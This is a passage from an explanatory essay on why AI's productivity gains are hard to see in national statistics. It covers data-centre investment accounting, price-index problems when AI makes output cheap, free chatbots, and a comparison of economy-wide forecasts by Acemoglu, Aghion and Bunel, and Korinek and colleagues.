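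Revenue can also overstate the national gain. Firms that bought AI to improve their products or reach customers more effectively had larger gains. Some of their extra sales probably came from competitors, and those sales cancel out in the national total. This may be one reason firms can report large gains without large gains in the economy as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy.

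### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise output per hour even if its users become no more productive, because building and running data centres also counts as output. The size of this effect depends on whether the equipment is made in the United States or imported.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $3 billion goes to American builders and suppliers and $7 billion to foreign makers of servers and chips. The Bureau of Economic Analysis records $10 billion of investment and subtracts $7 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $3 billion. Output per hour hardly changes, because the hours worked by the builders and suppliers are counted too.

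The effect on productivity comes later. Say the finished centre earns $4 billion a year from renting out computing power, uses $1 billion of electricity and other inputs, and employs very few people. If its customers are households or foreigners, GDP rises by $3 billion a year with almost no extra hours, so labour productivity rises. Total factor productivity rises only if the centre earns more than the normal return on its $10 billion of capital, including the imported part. If its customers are American firms that use the computing as an input, their costs rise by the same $4 billion, so GDP grows only if the computing helps them produce more.

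Official figures suggest that investment in information processing equipment added little to output growth until recently. In 2024 this equipment, which includes computers, communications and medical equipment, added 0.3 percentage points to growth in the capital that businesses used. Capital makes up roughly three-eighths of costs in the BLS calculation, so the contribution to output growth was about 0.1 percentage points. Total capital grew 2.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025, so the data centre boom had not yet raised its overall growth rate.

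Some of the later surge in spending also reflects higher prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to increase headline inflation.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. Earlier St. Louis Fed research, cited by Lichtenberg, estimated that using generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent by late 2024 compared with 2022. That would be over a quarter of all productivity growth in those two years. This estimate is hard to reconcile with nine in ten executives reporting no effect, unless workers kept much of the saved time for themselves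 or spent it on work that did not add to output.

### When AI makes things cheap

Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists who studied the earnings calls, has suggested that some of the gain may be real but not visible in revenue. When anyone can easily produce marketing material or animations, these become abundant and buyers pay less for them. Firms then get more work done per hour, but their revenue can fall.

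A price index corrects for this when the same sellers cut their prices, as with the market reports that fell from $1,000 to $450. It often fails to do so when buyers switch to a different kind of seller, as it did when factories switched to foreign parts.

Suppose households buy 100 custom illustrations a year at $50 each, and each takes an illustrator one hour. An AI service then offers illustrations for $1, and buyers switch to it for 60 of the 100. Illustrators still charge $50, and the AI service still charges $1. The table ignores the few hours worked at the AI company.

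| | Spending | Price index | Real output | Hours | Real output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5,000 | 100 | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| Index misses the switch | $2,060 | 100 | $2,060 | 40 | $51.50 |
| Index treats AI illustrations as equally good | $2,060 | 41.2 | $5,000 | 40 | $125 |
| Index treats AI illustrations as half as good | $2,060 | 58.9 | $3,500 | 40 | $87.50 |
| AI illustrations are free and the index misses the switch | $2,000 | 100 | $2,000 | 40 | $50 |

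If the AI illustrations are as good as the human ones, output per hour has risen 150 percent, but the statistics show a 3 percent gain and a collapse in output. To record the gain, statisticians would have to compare each AI illustration with the human one it replaced, estimate their relative quality, and treat the switch as a price cut in the price index. If they assumed equal quality when the AI illustrations were only half as good, measured real output would be 43 percent too high.

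This explanation probably accounts for less missing output than it first appears to. Other firms buy many of the things that AI makes cheap, such as marketing copy, and errors in the price of an intermediate input mostly cancel out in GDP. If publishers buy the 100 illustrations, their spending falls by $2,940. With an unchanged price index, the illustrators' measured output and the publishers' measured input both fall by $2,940. Measured value added moves from illustrators to publishers, and the total is unaffected as long as the price index for books is right. Comparisons between industries, including Syverson's, would still be distorted.

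Even a perfect index would give cheap products less weight. If a product makes up 1 percent of spending and its price falls 90 percent while people buy the same amount, its share of spending falls to about 0.1 percent. Doubling the quantity would then add about 0.1 percent to real output, rather than the 1 percent it would have added before. The lower weight is correct because people value an extra unit of something less when they already have plenty of it.

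Prices and profits do not yet suggest that falling prices are cancelling out gains on a large scale. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. If so, the price index may be treating better quality as a price increase, which would understate real output. BLS reports that output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. Labour's share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On average, then, firms were keeping much of the gain as profit instead of passing it on to customers. Chip makers and other sellers with high margins may have raised the average, so Ozkan could still be right about illustrators and copywriters.

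### Free AI services

Most ChatGPT users do not pay. When a chatbot is free, spending and price are both zero, so statisticians cannot calculate real output in the usual way, by dividing spending by price. The national accounts instead record the company's costs and any revenue from subscriptions or advertising.

Whether GDP includes the benefit of a free chatbot depends on who uses it. If a firm's staff use it to write better proposals, any extra sales appear in the firm's output. If someone uses it at home to understand a medical test or write a letter to a landlord, only that person gains, and GDP does not include the benefit. When the letter replaces a $200 letter from a lawyer, GDP falls by $200. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves home use of AI out of its model, noting that it lies largely outside GDP.

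The uncounted benefit of free AI services would have to be very large to matter for national growth. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so adding half a percent, or $150 billion, would require 150 million users to each get $1,000 a year of benefit beyond what they got from the tools they used before. Some people surely do, such as those who cannot afford a lawyer or a tutor, but the average is unknown. As with smartphones after 2004, these gains make life better but are not evidence that firms produce more per hour of work.

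### Forecasts and their assumptions

Most economy-wide forecasts use one formula, which rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If AI cuts the cost of certain tasks, total costs fall by that saving multiplied by the tasks' share of total costs:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks AI could affect × share of those where firms use it × average cost saving × labour's share of output

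Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those, and that it would save 27 percent of their cost. With an adjusted labour share of 53.5 percent, total factor productivity would rise by 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent, over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of two other forecasts.

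| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Of those, share done with AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | Total gain | Gain a year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
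| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues put the logarithm of the cost reduction into the formula, so multiplying the percentages in their rows gives a slightly smaller result.)

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast about ten times as much growth as Acemoglu. The largest source of the gap is their assumption that AI affects three times as many tasks. They also assume that firms use it in about twice as large a share of those tasks and that it saves one and a half times as much. Both forecasts date from 2024, before coding agents could do long tasks alone, so low estimates of how many tasks AI can affect now look more doubtful. Studies of software firms give less reason to raise the estimate of how much AI saves on finished work.

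The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues has nearly the same total gain as Acemoglu's, and its annual growth is higher only because the gain is spread over just six years. The largest difference between the modest and substantial scenarios is how widely firms use AI, which doubles in the substantial one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the scenarios, but their range includes a very small effect. The median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults imply growth close to that in the substantial scenario.

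Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. With labour at about 60 percent of costs, that corresponds to roughly 1.1 points of total factor productivity, about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap comes from the cost saving, since Claude appeared to cut task time by about 80 percent in a sample of conversations, three times Acemoglu's saving. The estimate also assumes that people everywhere will use AI for such tasks within ten years. It leaves out time spent checking answers outside the conversation, and it may include tasks that people would never have done without AI, as METR's work on speed and value would suggest.

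Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the University of Oxford, expects a small gain for a reason the formula leaves out. He argues that past technologies kept growth high for decades mainly by creating new products and industries, while the gains from doing existing work more cheaply run out. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether AI will create new products and industries as well as make existing work cheaper. Korinek and colleagues include faster research in their model, but it adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because a larger research budget raises the growth of ideas only slightly each year and physical experiments still slow research down. They say this estimate is probably a lower bound.

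Forecasts also differ in what they measure. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two 2023 forecasts of extra annual growth in labour productivity, 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, so these figures are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.07. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is 3.1 percent higher by 2030 but GDP is 8.3 percent higher, because firms invest more and move work from people to machines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in each of five groups, including economists, staff of AI companies and the general public, expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run.

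It will take years of data to distinguish between most of these forecasts. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. If it varies by about 1 point a year around its trend, a six-year average is uncertain by roughly 0.4 points. Acemoglu's forecast gain of 0.07 points would be undetectable, the substantial scenario's 0.51 points would be barely detectable, and only the extreme scenario's gain would be obvious. Measured growth could also fall short of a correct forecast, because the formula counts every fall in cost, while the official figures count only those recorded in the price index.
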